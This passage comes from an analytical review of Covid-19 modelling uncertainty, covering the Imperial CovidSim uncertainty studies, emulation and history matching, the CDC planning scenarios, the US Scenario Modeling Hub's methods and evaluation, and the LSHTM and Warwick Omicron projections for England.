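Edeling and colleagues tried to make the scenario more realistic in a third set of runs, using an R0 of 2.6 and thresholds estimated from hospital data. The seven-day average of new hospital admissions was 1,987 on 25 March, and 12 percent of patients were going to intensive care, which gave a threshold of 238 intensive care cases a week. The results hardly changed, and the team concluded that tuning the thresholds was not enough. But a seven-day average of admissions is normally a daily figure. If this one was, the weekly threshold should have been about 1,670, and the simulated measures started at a seventh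 of the right level, which is 8 to 14 days too early with cases doubling every three to five days. The conclusion may still be right, but this test supports it only weakly.

Rice and colleagues had more success by changing R0 and the start of the epidemic. They calibrated the model to about 15,600 deaths by 9 April and found that an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5 best matched the recorded deaths. Chance made little difference, since repeated runs with the same inputs varied by only about 5 percent in total deaths and five days in the timing of the peak.

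Report 9's bounds excluded an R0 of 3.0 or more, as did both of the scenarios that Edeling and colleagues sampled. The early evidence supported a wider range that would have included such values. Park and colleagues later pooled seven studies from January 2020 and got an interval of 2.1 to 4.6. Imperial had based its narrower range on the growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. Three more runs, at R0 values of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, would probably have improved the report more than putting distributions on all the other inputs.

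Because of the good fit, *Covid-19* (2020), a BMJ opinion piece linked to the paper, called the Imperial model "remarkably accurate" with hindsight. That overstates its accuracy as a forecast, because the researchers chose R0 and the starting point after seeing the data on deaths. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that changes to other inputs could have produced a similar fit.

A close match to deaths can also hide a fault in the model's structure. The best fit implied that about 10 percent of people had caught the virus in the first wave, whereas antibody surveys in June 2020 found about 5 percent. The surveys may have missed some infections, but care homes are another possible explanation, which both teams raise in different ways. CovidSim does not explicitly represent the spread of the virus in care homes and hospitals, where many of the deaths occurred. A model that omits this spread needs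 more infections in the general population to produce the same number of deaths. It can therefore match total deaths and still give a government a wrong estimate of how many people are immune, or of how much protecting care homes would achieve.

### Whether ministers needed the distribution

Coveney told Nature that Imperial had run the simulation correctly but had not known how to extract "the correct probabilistic description" from it. He also thought the group had done the best job possible in the circumstances. Ferguson accepted most of the argument for probabilistic forecasts, but replied that "we just weren't in a position to do that in March". By November 2020 his group was using a simpler model for the decision on England's second lockdown. The group could run this model several times a week and fit it to new data while allowing for uncertainty, which would have been much harder with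 CovidSim.

Tim Palmer, a climate physicist who pioneered this use of many simulations in weather forecasting, disagreed, telling Nature that only large ensembles on the most powerful computers would give the most reliable projections. The results for CovidSim support Ferguson's view. The model's main errors were in R0 and the early course of the epidemic, and frequent fitting to data corrects such errors sooner than running more simulations around the wrong values.

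In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson wrote that probabilistic analysis and sensitivity analysis are both ways of presenting uncertainty and that "neither reduces uncertainty". That is true of Edeling and colleagues' analysis, because it varied the inputs over plausible ranges without updating them on deaths or cases. But the two presentations are not equally informative, since the range of 5,600 to 12,000 could have led a minister to expect far fewer deaths under the strictest policy than the model showed to be likely with reasonable inputs.

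Coveney declined to say whether having the distribution would have changed the decision. Even the far tail of the first scenario, around 50,000 deaths, is about a fifth of the 250,000 projected for the best policy that only slowed the epidemic. A proper comparison would run both policies with the same sampled inputs, as Elderd and colleagues did for smallpox, but the study sampled inputs for only one. Still, the gap is so large that the choice between the two strategies looks sound. The distribution would have been more useful for later choices, such as how low to set the thresholds and how many beds to prepare. The epidemiologist Rowland Kao told Nature that the government also had other models to compare.

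The journal that published the study also ran a comment on it, Leung and Wu (2021), in *Quantifying the uncertainty of CovidSim*.

### Ruling out inputs with a fast substitute

Edeling and colleagues suggested, as a next step, building a substitute for CovidSim that takes little computing and using it to update the inputs with observed data. Vernon and colleagues, a team led from Durham University, did something similar in *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE* (2022). JUNE is another very detailed simulation of Covid-19 that came out of the same Royal Society initiative, and it takes too much computing for anyone to search its inputs thoroughly by running it directly.

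An emulator is a statistical model of the simulation. The analyst runs the full simulation at a limited number of input values, and the emulator predicts its results at other values and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In Report 9's table, for example, a threshold of 200 led to 17,000 deaths at an R0 of 2.2 and 24,000 at 2.4, so a smooth curve gives about 20,000 at 2.3, with little uncertainty. An R0 of 3.3 is so far outside the runs that they barely constrain the curve, and a good emulator would give a very large uncertainty there. The polynomial that guided the adaptive sampling of CovidSim is also a simple emulator, although it gives no measure of its own uncertainty.

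History matching then uses the emulator to discard inputs that the data contradict. For each set of inputs $x$, the analyst calculates an implausibility:

$$I(x) = \frac{|z - \mathrm{E}[f(x)]|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{emulator}} + V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{model}}}}.$$

The numerator is the distance between the observation $z$ and the emulator's prediction of the simulation's output $f(x)$. The denominator combines three variances, which represent the emulator's uncertainty, errors in the data, and the expected gap between even a well-tuned simulation and reality. A common rule is to reject inputs with an implausibility above 3.

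Suppose that 40,000 people have died and the emulator predicts 15,000 deaths for some set of inputs. Let the three standard deviations be 5,000 for the emulator, 2,000 for the data and 8,000 for the model. The implausibility is 2.6, below the cutoff of 3, so the inputs are kept. The analyst then runs the full simulation at more points in that region. If this lowers the emulator's standard deviation to 1,000 and the prediction stays the same, the implausibility rises to just above 3 and the inputs are ruled out. Repeating these steps rules out more inputs, and the computationally intensive simulation runs only in regions that have not been ruled out.

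Vernon and colleagues used this approach to search JUNE's inputs for regions that gave reasonable matches to observed data. The test of CovidSim had no such step and kept every combination of inputs in the sampled ranges, including those that produced growth far slower than Britain had already seen.

The surviving inputs have no probabilities attached. If the analyst runs the simulation at each of them and reports the lowest and highest results, the range between them excludes results from input combinations that contradict the data. An analyst who wants probabilities can start a full Bayesian analysis from the surviving region and waste far fewer runs.

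The term for the model's own error accounts for structural uncertainty, which neither Report 9 nor the test of CovidSim included. Somebody has to choose its size, and the choice affects which inputs are rejected. In the example above, leaving the term out would raise the first implausibility from 2.6 to 4.6, and the inputs would be rejected immediately. With a very large value, no inputs would be rejected. If no inputs survive with a reasonable allowance for model error, the fault lies in the model's structure or the scenario. CovidSim might well have failed this way with R0 fixed at 2.4 and the epidemic starting as late as Report 9 assumed. An analyst who matched it to antibody surveys as well as deaths could also have rejected a fit that reached the right number of deaths through twice as many infections as the surveys found.

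## US Covid-19 planning scenarios and the Scenario Modeling Hub

Two months after Report 9, the CDC published low and high values for Covid-19 that modellers across the US government could use. The first edition of its *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios*, dated 20 May 2020, gives four combinations of these bounds and a best estimate, but assigns no probabilities to them. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which brought academic teams together from December 2020, also built its scenarios from pairs of low and high values, but had each team supply a probability distribution within every scenario. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) later compared the hub's projections with what happened.

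### How far the CDC's bounds moved

The CDC's scenarios are inputs for other people's models. Two combine a low R0 with low severity, and two combine a high R0 with high severity. The scenarios in each pair differ in how much people without symptoms contribute to transmission. No scenario describes a very contagious but mild virus, or a severe one that spreads slowly.

The CDC revised the values three times. The table gives each best estimate, with the low and high values in brackets.

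| Edition | R0 | Share who die | Among |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2.5 (2.0 to 3.0) | 0.4% (0.2% to 1.0%) | people with symptoms |
| July 2020 | 2.5 (2.0 to 4.0) | 0.65% | everyone infected |
| September 2020 | 2.5 (2.0 to 4.0) | 5.4% (2.8% to 9.3%) | infected people aged 70 and over |
| March 2021 | 2.5 (2.0 to 4.0) | 9% (2.6% to 27%) | infected people aged 65 and over |

The July values of R0 come from *Missing science* (Bhatia, Sledge and Baral, 2022). The July fatality rate comes from *CDC's Latest Estimated COVID-19 Infection Fatality Ratio*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

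The fatality rates are hard to compare because each edition describes a different group. In May, the best estimate was that 35 percent of infections cause no symptoms, so its fatality rate of 0.4 percent among people with symptoms equals 0.26 percent among everyone infected. The July estimate was 0.65 percent among everyone infected, 2.5 times as high. According to the SIR formula, an R0 of 2.5 would infect 89 percent of 330 million Americans if nobody did anything about the virus. The best estimate of deaths in such an epidemic therefore rose from about 770,000 to 1.9 million in seven weeks.

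The highest fatality rate in the May scenarios was 0.8 percent of infected people. Critics immediately pointed out that this was too low for a worst case. It was below the rate New York City had already experienced, which early analyses estimated at 0.86 to 0.93 percent, according to BuzzFeed News. The scenario with the most transmission from people without symptoms had a lower fatality rate, 0.5 percent, because it assumed that half of infections cause no symptoms.

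Weighting the later rates by the age structure of the US population gives a rough overall figure, assuming people of all ages are equally likely to catch the virus. The result is 0.7 percent in September, with bounds of 0.4 and 1.3 percent, and 1.6 percent in March 2021, with bounds of 0.5 and 5 percent. The September upper bound was too low, and fell below the best estimate of six months later. The March upper bound was implausibly high, at more than five times the estimate for New York City.

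Much of this movement came from changes in method. CDC based the September bounds on the lowest and highest estimates for six European regions, and its figures for people aged 70 and over left out those over 80, who are at the greatest risk. For the final edition, CDC switched to a meta-analysis covering many countries and US cities, and deliberately widened the range to reflect variation between places and over time. As a result, the range for older people was wider after a year of data.

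Even within one edition, the bounds have different meanings. In the September edition, the bounds for R0 came from the widest confidence interval in one early study of Wuhan. The bounds for the share of infections without symptoms combined the lower limit of one study's interval with the upper limit of another's. The bounds for the infectiousness of people without symptoms were assumptions based on studies of viral shedding. A modeller who set all of these inputs to their upper bounds could not have said how unlikely the combination was.

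The R0 range hardly changed, but that does not show it was right. In a footnote, the CDC cited an estimate of 5.7 for Wuhan and a range of 4.0 to 7.1 for Europe and the United States, nearly all of it above the CDC's own upper bound. The CDC could have argued for leaving these estimates out because they came from the group whose result depended so heavily on a fast growth rate, but it did not make that argument. Bhatia and colleagues found that most of the transmission estimates relied on foreign data from the first months of the pandemic, and that the government did not reassess most of them later. In the final edition, the CDC warned that its values did not reflect new variants, and two weeks later the Alpha variant was dominant in the United States.

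### Two uncertainties at two levels each

In a typical round, the hub's organisers choose two important factors, set each at two levels and ask for projections for all four combinations. In May 2021, for example, the factors were how many people would refuse vaccination and how contagious the Delta variant was. Unlike the CDC's scenarios, this design separates the effects of the two factors and shows whether the effect of one depends on the level of the other. British modellers also used this design for Omicron in England.

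The teams' probability distributions account for everything outside the two factors, except a few assumptions the organisers set, such as how well vaccines work. Between four and nine teams took part in each round. For each scenario and state, each team gave 23 percentiles of weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the next 12 to 52 weeks.

The choice of factors matters a great deal because the design explores only two. Runge and colleagues describe this choice as an implicit sensitivity analysis. Designers sometimes test candidate factors in a simplified model, but they often rely on judgement. Finding the most influential inputs to CovidSim took thousands of runs, whereas the hub had to settle its whole design in about a month.

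Organisers can include more factors by varying some of them together. In December 2021, they wanted to vary Omicron's severity, transmissibility and ability to evade immunity, which would have taken eight scenarios. They reduced these to four by pairing low transmissibility with high immune evasion, and high transmissibility with low immune evasion. The omitted combinations probably mattered little, because either pairing could explain Omicron's fast early spread. In an earlier round, they grouped the most optimistic choices for three policies into one level and the most pessimistic into the other. This also reduces the number of scenarios, but readers can't tell which policy caused the difference in results.

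Runge and colleagues also distinguish factors that somebody controls from those that nobody does. How a factor is classed depends on who is using the scenarios and when. They classed vaccination as a decision in the first four rounds, when health agencies were working out how to allocate doses and how hard to promote vaccination. By May 2021 the agencies seemed resigned to people's choices, so vaccination became an uncertainty. A hospital manager would have seen vaccination as an uncertainty from the start.

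Six of the first 17 rounds compared decisions under different assumptions about an uncertain factor. In each round, the better decision was the same whichever assumption was used. Runge and colleagues call this a relief for decision makers but wonder whether the hub had picked the uncertainties that mattered most. Another explanation is that these rounds mostly compared more vaccination with less and measured the results in cases, hospital admissions and deaths. More vaccination is almost certain to do better on those measures, however the virus behaves. The better decision would be more likely to change if the comparison included the cost of the programme, as it did in the 1999 influenza study.

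### Combining the teams' distributions

The hub combines the teams' results separately for each scenario. Its main method, the linear opinion pool, averages probabilities. If $F_i(x)$ is the probability that team $i$ gives to an outcome of $x$ or less, the combined probability from $n$ teams is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(x).$$

The alternative, Vincent averaging, takes the mean or median of the teams' percentiles. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one team expects about 100 deaths and another about 200, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the percentiles gives a 95 percent interval from 130 to 170, a range that both teams consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives an interval from 84 to 216, with most of the probability near 100 and near 200.

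Vincent averaging makes sense if all the teams are estimating the same distribution with some noise, because averaging partly cancels the noise. The linear opinion pool treats each model as a different hypothesis about the epidemic, so disagreement between teams widens the combined distribution. It is therefore better when structural uncertainty is large, and the hub began using a version of it in its fourth round.

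In this version, the organisers drop the highest and lowest of the teams' probabilities at each value of $x$ and average the rest. Suppose five teams put the chance of more than 100,000 admissions in a week at 0, 0, 2, 3 and 30 percent. The plain average is 7 percent, so 100,000 lies inside the combined 95 percent interval. After trimming, the average is 1.7 percent, and 100,000 lies outside it. Trimming protects the result from one badly wrong model, but it also discards a useful warning if the one team with a high estimate is right. Overall, the trimmed version scored better than the untrimmed pool or the median of the percentiles.

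The hub does not average across scenarios, because that would require a probability for each one, so a user gets four separate distributions.

### Scoring a scenario that did not quite happen

Howerton and colleagues scored the distributions with the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $o$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

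$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-o,\; o-u,\; 0),$$

and lower is better. Suppose a 95 percent interval runs from 10,000 to 20,000 admissions and the outcome is 21,000. The width contributes 10,000 and the miss contributes 40 times 1,000, for a score of 50,000. A much wider interval, from 5,000 to 30,000, would have scored 25,000. If the outcome had been 19,000, the narrower interval would have won. The full score is a weighted average over 11 intervals and the error of the median.

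A low–high range cannot be scored this way because it has no $\alpha$. Someone would have to choose one after the event by deciding how confident the modeller had been, and the score would depend on that choice. If the range from 10,000 to 20,000 were a 50 percent interval, the penalty would be 4 times the miss and the score would be 14,000 instead of 50,000.

The hub's distributions avoid this problem but still depend on their scenarios. A projection may be wrong because the model was poor or because the scenario's assumptions about vaccination or variants did not hold, and the two errors can cancel out. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) separates them by estimating what a model would have projected for the conditions that actually occurred.

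Suppose two hypothetical models project hospital admissions if 60 or 80 percent of people are vaccinated. Model A projects 100,000 and 60,000, and model B projects 85,000 and 75,000. Vaccination then reaches 70 percent, and there are 90,000 admissions. Halfway between its two scenarios, each model gives 80,000, so both are 10,000 too low at the actual vaccination level. But if an evaluator compares the published scenarios with the outcome and averages the absolute errors, model A is off by 20,000 and model B by 10,000. Model B has the smaller average error only because it projects a smaller effect from vaccination.

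Interpolating like this is safer when the levels are close together, because the effect between them is then more likely to follow a straight line. But levels that are further apart cover more possible futures and make differences easier to detect. The alternative is for the teams to rerun their models with the actual conditions, which Howerton and colleagues recommend but did not do. A vaccine committee often most needs to know how many admissions higher vaccination would prevent. Neither method can show whether raising vaccination from 60 to 80 percent would have prevented 40,000 admissions or 10,000, because only one level of vaccination occurred.

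Howerton and colleagues took a simpler approach and discarded all weeks after a variant not included in the scenarios became dominant. For each remaining week, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to reality, or two scenarios if the data did not show which was closer. This left 292 weeks from the 14 published rounds, with two scenarios kept for 173 of those weeks.

If the models were well calibrated, these selected projections should have scored better than those from the other scenarios or the discarded weeks. They did so in only 57 percent of comparisons. In the rest, projections with less realistic assumptions did at least as well, presumably in some cases because a wrong assumption offset a fault in the model.

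### How often reality fell between the two levels

The evaluators could check 19 of the factors against later data. For 14 of them, the real value fell between the low and high levels, or did so in at least half of the weeks.

| Factor | Checked | Real value between the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine uptake | 11 | 6 |
| Transmissibility of a variant | 5 | 5 |
| Severity of a variant | 2 | 2 |
| Waning of immunity | 1 | 1 |

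All five failures concerned vaccine uptake, perhaps because the public's behaviour was harder to anticipate than the biology of the virus. But the tests of uptake were also stricter, because the government counted vaccinations closely, whereas published estimates of a variant's properties vary. One estimate for Delta was above the hub's range. The evaluators could not check the seven factors that concerned social distancing or immune evasion after the first Omicron wave, because they had no suitable data.

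Runge and colleagues suggest 80 to 95 percent intervals for many purposes. If the levels had marked the ends of such intervals, about 15 to 18 of the 19 should have contained the real value. The actual count of 14 is a little low, but the hub never attached a probability to its levels. The check also doesn't penalize width, so designers could always pass it by setting the levels extremely far apart.

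### How the projections scored

The next table covers only the selected weeks and scenarios. A relative score below 1 means that the hub did better than the alternative.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of combined 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of the median team's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
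| Score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Combining the models helped a great deal. The combined projection was among the three best in 39 of 42 comparisons, although it came first in only 19. Its 95 percent intervals contained about 80 percent of outcomes, while a typical team's contained fewer than half. Howerton and colleagues describe the combined coverage as near the target, which is generous given that it fell about 15 percentage points short even after the evaluators had removed the periods when the scenarios were clearly wrong.

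On average, the hub's projections scored much better than the assumption that numbers would stay at their current level, but in the worst round for cases they scored more than three times as badly. They also did worse than a separate project's four-week-ahead forecasts. Those forecasts used data that did not yet exist when the hub made most of its projections, so a hospital planning six months ahead could not have had them. But the hub had an advantage that the forecasters did not, because its most realistic scenario was chosen afterwards.

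Increases were the hardest to anticipate. The median projection correctly showed whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat in 43 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, but it showed an increase in only 24 percent of the weeks when one occurred. This is partly because the method used to combine the teams' projections can give a flat median when the teams expect waves at different times, much as date-by-date summaries hid the peaks in the Danish simulations. The 95th percentile showed 46 percent of increases but also gave more false alarms.

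The hub's nearly 1.8 million individual projections make these results look more certain than they are. Projections for neighbouring states and successive weeks cover the same waves, so the evidence effectively comes from 14 rounds and a few waves.

### What happened when new variants arrived

Variants that the scenarios had not included invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The scenarios were about five weeks old by the time the hub published its results. The organisers cancelled another round because Omicron had made it obsolete before publication.

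Projections could be poor even when the scenarios included a new variant. The two rounds in the summer of 2021 used realistic values for Delta's transmissibility, and the earlier one also used realistic vaccination levels, yet both missed the size and timing of the Delta wave and scored worse than rounds from any other period. The evaluators suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in severity and serial interval, and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low. The two scenario factors did not include any of these, and the teams' distributions did not allow enough for them. The rounds still gave a useful warning that cases would rise again.

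The two rounds on the first Omicron wave were among the best. Early data from South Africa helped the organisers choose the levels, and the projections covered only three months. Omicron also infected people so readily despite earlier immunity that differences in immunity between places mattered less than usual. The next round, in March 2022, did badly although its assumptions about waning immunity agreed with later research. That round specified how long protection lasts on average and how low it falls, but the teams used different curves between those points, so the same two values led to very different results in different models.

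After Omicron, the organisers regularly included a hypothetical immune-evading variant in their scenarios. Howerton and colleagues treated these scenarios as valid for the whole projection period because they seemed consistent with events. This was a weaker test than earlier rounds faced, because there were no data on immune evasion to contradict the scenarios. Projections from the last three rounds evaluated were roughly correct about the size of later waves but less accurate about their timing.

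### From pandemic response to seasonal planning

The hub has since concentrated on vaccine policy. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* projected that the year from April 2024 would be about as bad as the one before, and that recommending vaccination for everyone would reduce hospital admissions and deaths by 10 to 20 percent compared with no recommendation. Later counts can be used to check the projected burden but not the reduction, because the country could follow only one of the two policies.

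The four separate distributions are not enough for that comparison. If admissions could range from 400,000 to 900,000 under one policy and from 350,000 to 800,000 under another, the overlap does little to show which policy is better, because a virus that produced a high number under one would also produce a high number under the other. Runge and colleagues recommend pairing the runs, as the smallpox study did. Pairing is harder for the hub, because a team may have to refit its model for each scenario, and chance events differ from run to run.

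The 19th round went further towards comparing decisions. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports projections by eight teams for April 2025 to April 2026 in five scenarios about vaccine recommendations and timing. The choices included vaccinating only people at high risk or everyone eligible, and starting in late June or mid-August. No scenario covers a new variant, so any uncertainty about the virus has to come from the teams' own distributions. This design suits a committee choosing a policy, but a hospital preparing for a bad winter might learn more from scenarios that vary the virus.

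The organisers also run an influenza hub, which Loo, Howerton and colleagues describe alongside the Covid-19 hub in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*. Shared software now handles much of the routine collecting, combining and scoring of projections. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* suggests that such software could have allowed the US Covid-19 forecasting project to start earlier, and could help similar projects launch faster in future emergencies.

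Similar designs now cover several diseases at once. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) projected that combined admissions would change by between a 31 percent fall and a 55 percent rise from the previous season, depending on variants and vaccination. The projections captured the joint peak of the three diseases but missed the several separate waves of Covid-19. A hospital relying on them could have been ready for the worst weeks of winter but short of staff at other times of the year.

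## The Omicron wave in England

In December 2021, a team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) used the same two-by-two design as the US hub to project the Omicron wave in England. Health officials had confirmed the country's first cases of the variant on 27 November, and infections were soon doubling every two to three days. Nobody knew how well vaccines would work against it or how often it would put people in hospital. A University of Warwick team made its own projections at the same time, and both teams' results went to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers.

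### Four scenarios with narrow intervals

In *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England*, Barnard, Davies and colleagues varied the effectiveness of booster vaccines and Omicron's immune escape, its ability to infect people who already have some immunity. They assumed that antibodies neutralised Omicron 5.1 times less well than Delta, the dominant variant at the time, for low escape and 12.8 times less well for high escape. They used a published curve to convert these figures into vaccine effectiveness. Protection against infection after a booster ranged from 44 percent in the worst scenario to 79 percent in the best.

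The table shows their 11 December results for 1 December to 30 April, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. All four scenarios assume "Plan B", the restrictions England had just announced, which included masks, working from home and vaccine certificates for some venues.

| Immune escape | Booster effectiveness | Hospital admissions | Deaths | Peak daily admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 175,000 (139,000 to 198,000) | 24,700 | 2,410 (1,760 to 3,570) |
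| Low | Low | 306,000 (260,000 to 335,000) | 45,400 | 4,350 (3,160 to 6,190) |
| High | High | 318,000 (254,000 to 359,000) | 47,100 | 4,500 (3,280 to 6,540) |
| High | Low | 492,000 (418,000 to 537,000) | 74,800 | 7,190 (5,230 to 10,040) |

Each interval comes from runs with escape and booster effectiveness fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty about both. The interval for the most optimistic scenario ends at 198,000 admissions, and the one for the most pessimistic starts at 418,000. The gap between them is wider than the two intervals combined, and the intervals for the middle scenarios cover only part of this gap. A total of 220,000 admissions would have been plausible, but it lies outside all four intervals.

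If the four scenarios were equally likely, about 96 percent of the variance in admissions would come from differences between them and 4 percent from uncertainty within them. LSHTM's public announcement, *Modelling the potential impact of Omicron in England*, gave the extreme scenarios with their intervals. A reader who saw "175,000 (95% CI: 139,000–198,000)" on its own could easily have taken 198,000 for a realistic upper limit.

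The team's charts had date-by-date bands like the Danish ones, which understated peaks. The team avoided this problem by also marking the height of the peak in each of 50 individual runs.

### An optimistic scenario with pessimistic severity

Barnard and colleagues at LSHTM assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta in a person with no immunity. Warwick's team (Keeling, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues) found no credible claims that it was more severe, so *Short-term Projections based on Early Omicron Variant Dynamics in England* tested values from 10 to 100 percent of Delta's severity. Even LSHTM's "most optimistic" scenario therefore used the highest severity in Warwick's range. Lowering severity to 10 percent of Delta's would have cut that scenario's 175,000 admissions to roughly 17,500. The highest of LSHTM's four central estimates would then have been 28 times the lowest, instead of 2.8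 times.

LSHTM tested other inputs, such as booster uptake and the number of infections arriving from abroad. In a later analysis, it found that hospital admissions would be 15 percent higher if boosters wore off after four months instead of six. That effect is small compared with the possible range of severity. Among unvaccinated people, Omicron's risk of hospital admission later proved to be about 30 percent of Delta's.

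SPI-M-O (2021), the government's expert group on epidemic modelling, wrote on 19 December that the possible outcomes "cannot be given prior probabilities" and that ministers would have to decide before the uncertainties were resolved. Both teams had taken Delta's severity as their starting point because they lacked robust evidence on Omicron's.

Evidence on severity began to arrive within days. On 23 December, SAGE considered an estimate from South Africa that Omicron carried 20 percent of Delta's risk of hospital admission (interval 10 to 30 percent). Imperial College's estimate from British data was 65 to 89 percent. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) describes both. The two ranges did not overlap, but both were below 100 percent. A wide distribution would have been crude, but fixing severity at 100 percent was in effect a much stronger assumption,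 because it put all the probability at one end of the range.

On 22 December, LSHTM added a scenario in which Omicron was 70 percent as severe as Delta. In the accompanying slides, *Omicron scenarios*, Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) also tried to clear up what they called "substantial confusion" about the word "severity". The 100 percent scenario assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta only in people with no immunity. The average Omicron infection was still less severe in that scenario, because many of the people infected had some protection.

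In Warwick's 100 percent scenario, by contrast, the share of infected people admitted to hospital was about twice as large as with Delta in the preceding months, according to SPI-M-O, because the model assumed that vaccines would lose much of their protection among the elderly. In Warwick's 50 percent scenario, the share was about the same as with Delta. The label "as severe as Delta" therefore meant a higher risk per infection in Warwick's projections than in the other team's.

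### Inputs that could not vary independently

Both teams did account for one important link between inputs, the one between Omicron's inherent contagiousness and its ability to infect people who were immune to Delta. Either could explain its fast spread, and the early counts showed how fast it was growing but not how much each contributed.

For each level of escape, Barnard and colleagues chose the transmissibility that reproduced a growth rate of 0.29 a day. Omicron had to be 30 to 35 percent more transmissible than Delta with low escape, and 5 to 10 percent less transmissible with high escape. If they had combined high escape with the higher transmissibility, growth would have been about 0.37 a day, given their assumptions about the time between infections. That would have produced about five times as many infections after three weeks and contradicted the data they had.

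This is the trade-off from the worked example, where $R_0$ and the infectious period had to change together. It also explains why high escape led to a larger epidemic even though the virus was less transmissible. When two epidemics start growing at the same speed, the one with more susceptible people can grow for longer.

Warwick fitted much the same growth with very different values for immunity and transmissibility. It assumed that a past infection gave 90 percent protection against Omicron, whereas LSHTM assumed 24 to 44 percent. To match the growth despite this higher protection, Warwick had to make Omicron 3.18 times as transmissible as Delta. LSHTM's highest value was about 2.05, even after it revised its values upwards. Warwick's main assumption thus lay outside LSHTM's low and high bounds, and the early growth data could not show which was right.

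SPI-M-O also wrote that if Omicron were only 20 percent as severe as Delta, its transmissibility "must be much higher" to account for the observed growth, so many people would still end up in hospital. An analyst who lowered severity without raising transmissibility would then get too mild a projection.

Lower severity implies higher transmissibility if people avoid severe illness because their immunity still works well, since a variant with less immune escape must be more transmissible to grow as fast. The link does not hold for a virus that is simply milder, because the growth of infections does not depend on how many infected people need a hospital bed. Warwick's calculations did not include the link. Its projected peak with Delta's severity was 18,000 to 42,000 admissions a day. A fifth of that is 3,600 to 8,400, close to the 3,000 to 9,000 that SPI-M-O quoted for 20 percent of Delta's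 severity. Whether two inputs are linked can depend on why one of them is low, and a correlation between them would not show the reason.

### The projections and the recorded wave

*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2023) gives the recorded peaks as seven-day averages: 2,040 admissions a day on 1 January 2022, 16,696 beds occupied on 12 January, and 253 deaths a day on 19 January. The next table compares the admissions peak with successive projections that assumed no restrictions beyond Plan B. The dates are when the results went to SAGE or, for the first and last versions, when the teams completed them.

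| Version | Assumptions | Projected peak of daily admissions |
|---|---|---|
| LSHTM, 11 December | Most optimistic | 1,760 to 3,570 |
| LSHTM, 11 December | Most pessimistic | 5,230 to 10,040 |
| Warwick, 16 December | As severe as Delta | 17,000 to 43,000 |
| LSHTM, 23 December | Most optimistic | 4,000 to 7,000 |
| LSHTM, 23 December | Most pessimistic | 9,000 to 18,000 |
| Warwick, 23 December | 50% as severe as Delta | 9,300 to 21,300 |
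| Warwick, 6 January | 20% as severe, half the generation time | About 2,000 |
| **Recorded** | | **2,040** |

LSHTM's first optimistic scenario contained the recorded peak, but the second version, which used more data, did not. Omicron had been growing faster than the first version assumed, so the team raised the variant's transmissibility by about half in every scenario. SPI-M-O noted that results were very sensitive to such changes because infections were doubling so quickly. The data justified the correction, but it made the projection worse because the slow growth in the first version had been offsetting other errors, including an assumed severity that was too high, which remained uncorrected.

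Manley and colleagues do not give total admissions from December to April, but the peaks they report rule out the most pessimistic scenario. The highest seven-day average was 2,116 admissions a day, during a second wave in March caused by another form of Omicron. If all 151 days had matched that average, there would have been about 320,000 admissions, well below the scenario's lower limit of 418,000. The same calculation for deaths gives at most about 38,000. The lower limits for the two middle scenarios were 37,100 and 38,600 deaths, so those scenarios were almost certainly too high as well.

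Warwick's projection for 50 percent severity had a central peak of 13,600 admissions a day, about 7 times the recorded peak, and 2,890 deaths a day, about 11 times the recorded peak. Warwick had scaled both outcomes by the same factor, but deaths fell further than admissions.

The published comparison for hospital beds is a Spectator article from January 2022, *Sage ‘scenarios’ vs actual*. In it, Simmons read LSHTM's charts of 19 December as showing peaks of 45,000 to 70,000 occupied beds with low escape and 80,000 to 120,000 with high escape. Even 45,000 would be 2.7 times the official peak of the Omicron wave. SPI-M-O gave no exact figures when it described the charts, but it said the projected peaks in bed occupancy were similar to or above the January 2021 peak of 34,336, which is consistent with his reading.

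### Why more data did not settle the peak

In their retrospective analysis, Keeling and Dyson use the SIR model to show how little the early growth rate reveals. At the time when most people are infectious, the daily number of new infections that will lead to a hospital admission, as a share of the population, is

$$\mu S_0\,\frac{r\rho - \ln(1 + r\rho)}{\rho(1 + r\rho)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of infections that lead to admission, $S_0$ is the share of people initially susceptible, $r$ is the growth rate and $\rho$ is the infectious period. Early counts give a good estimate of $r$ but very little information about the other three. Doubling $\mu$ and halving $S_0$ leaves the result unchanged, so even a good record of admissions is not enough to estimate the two separately.

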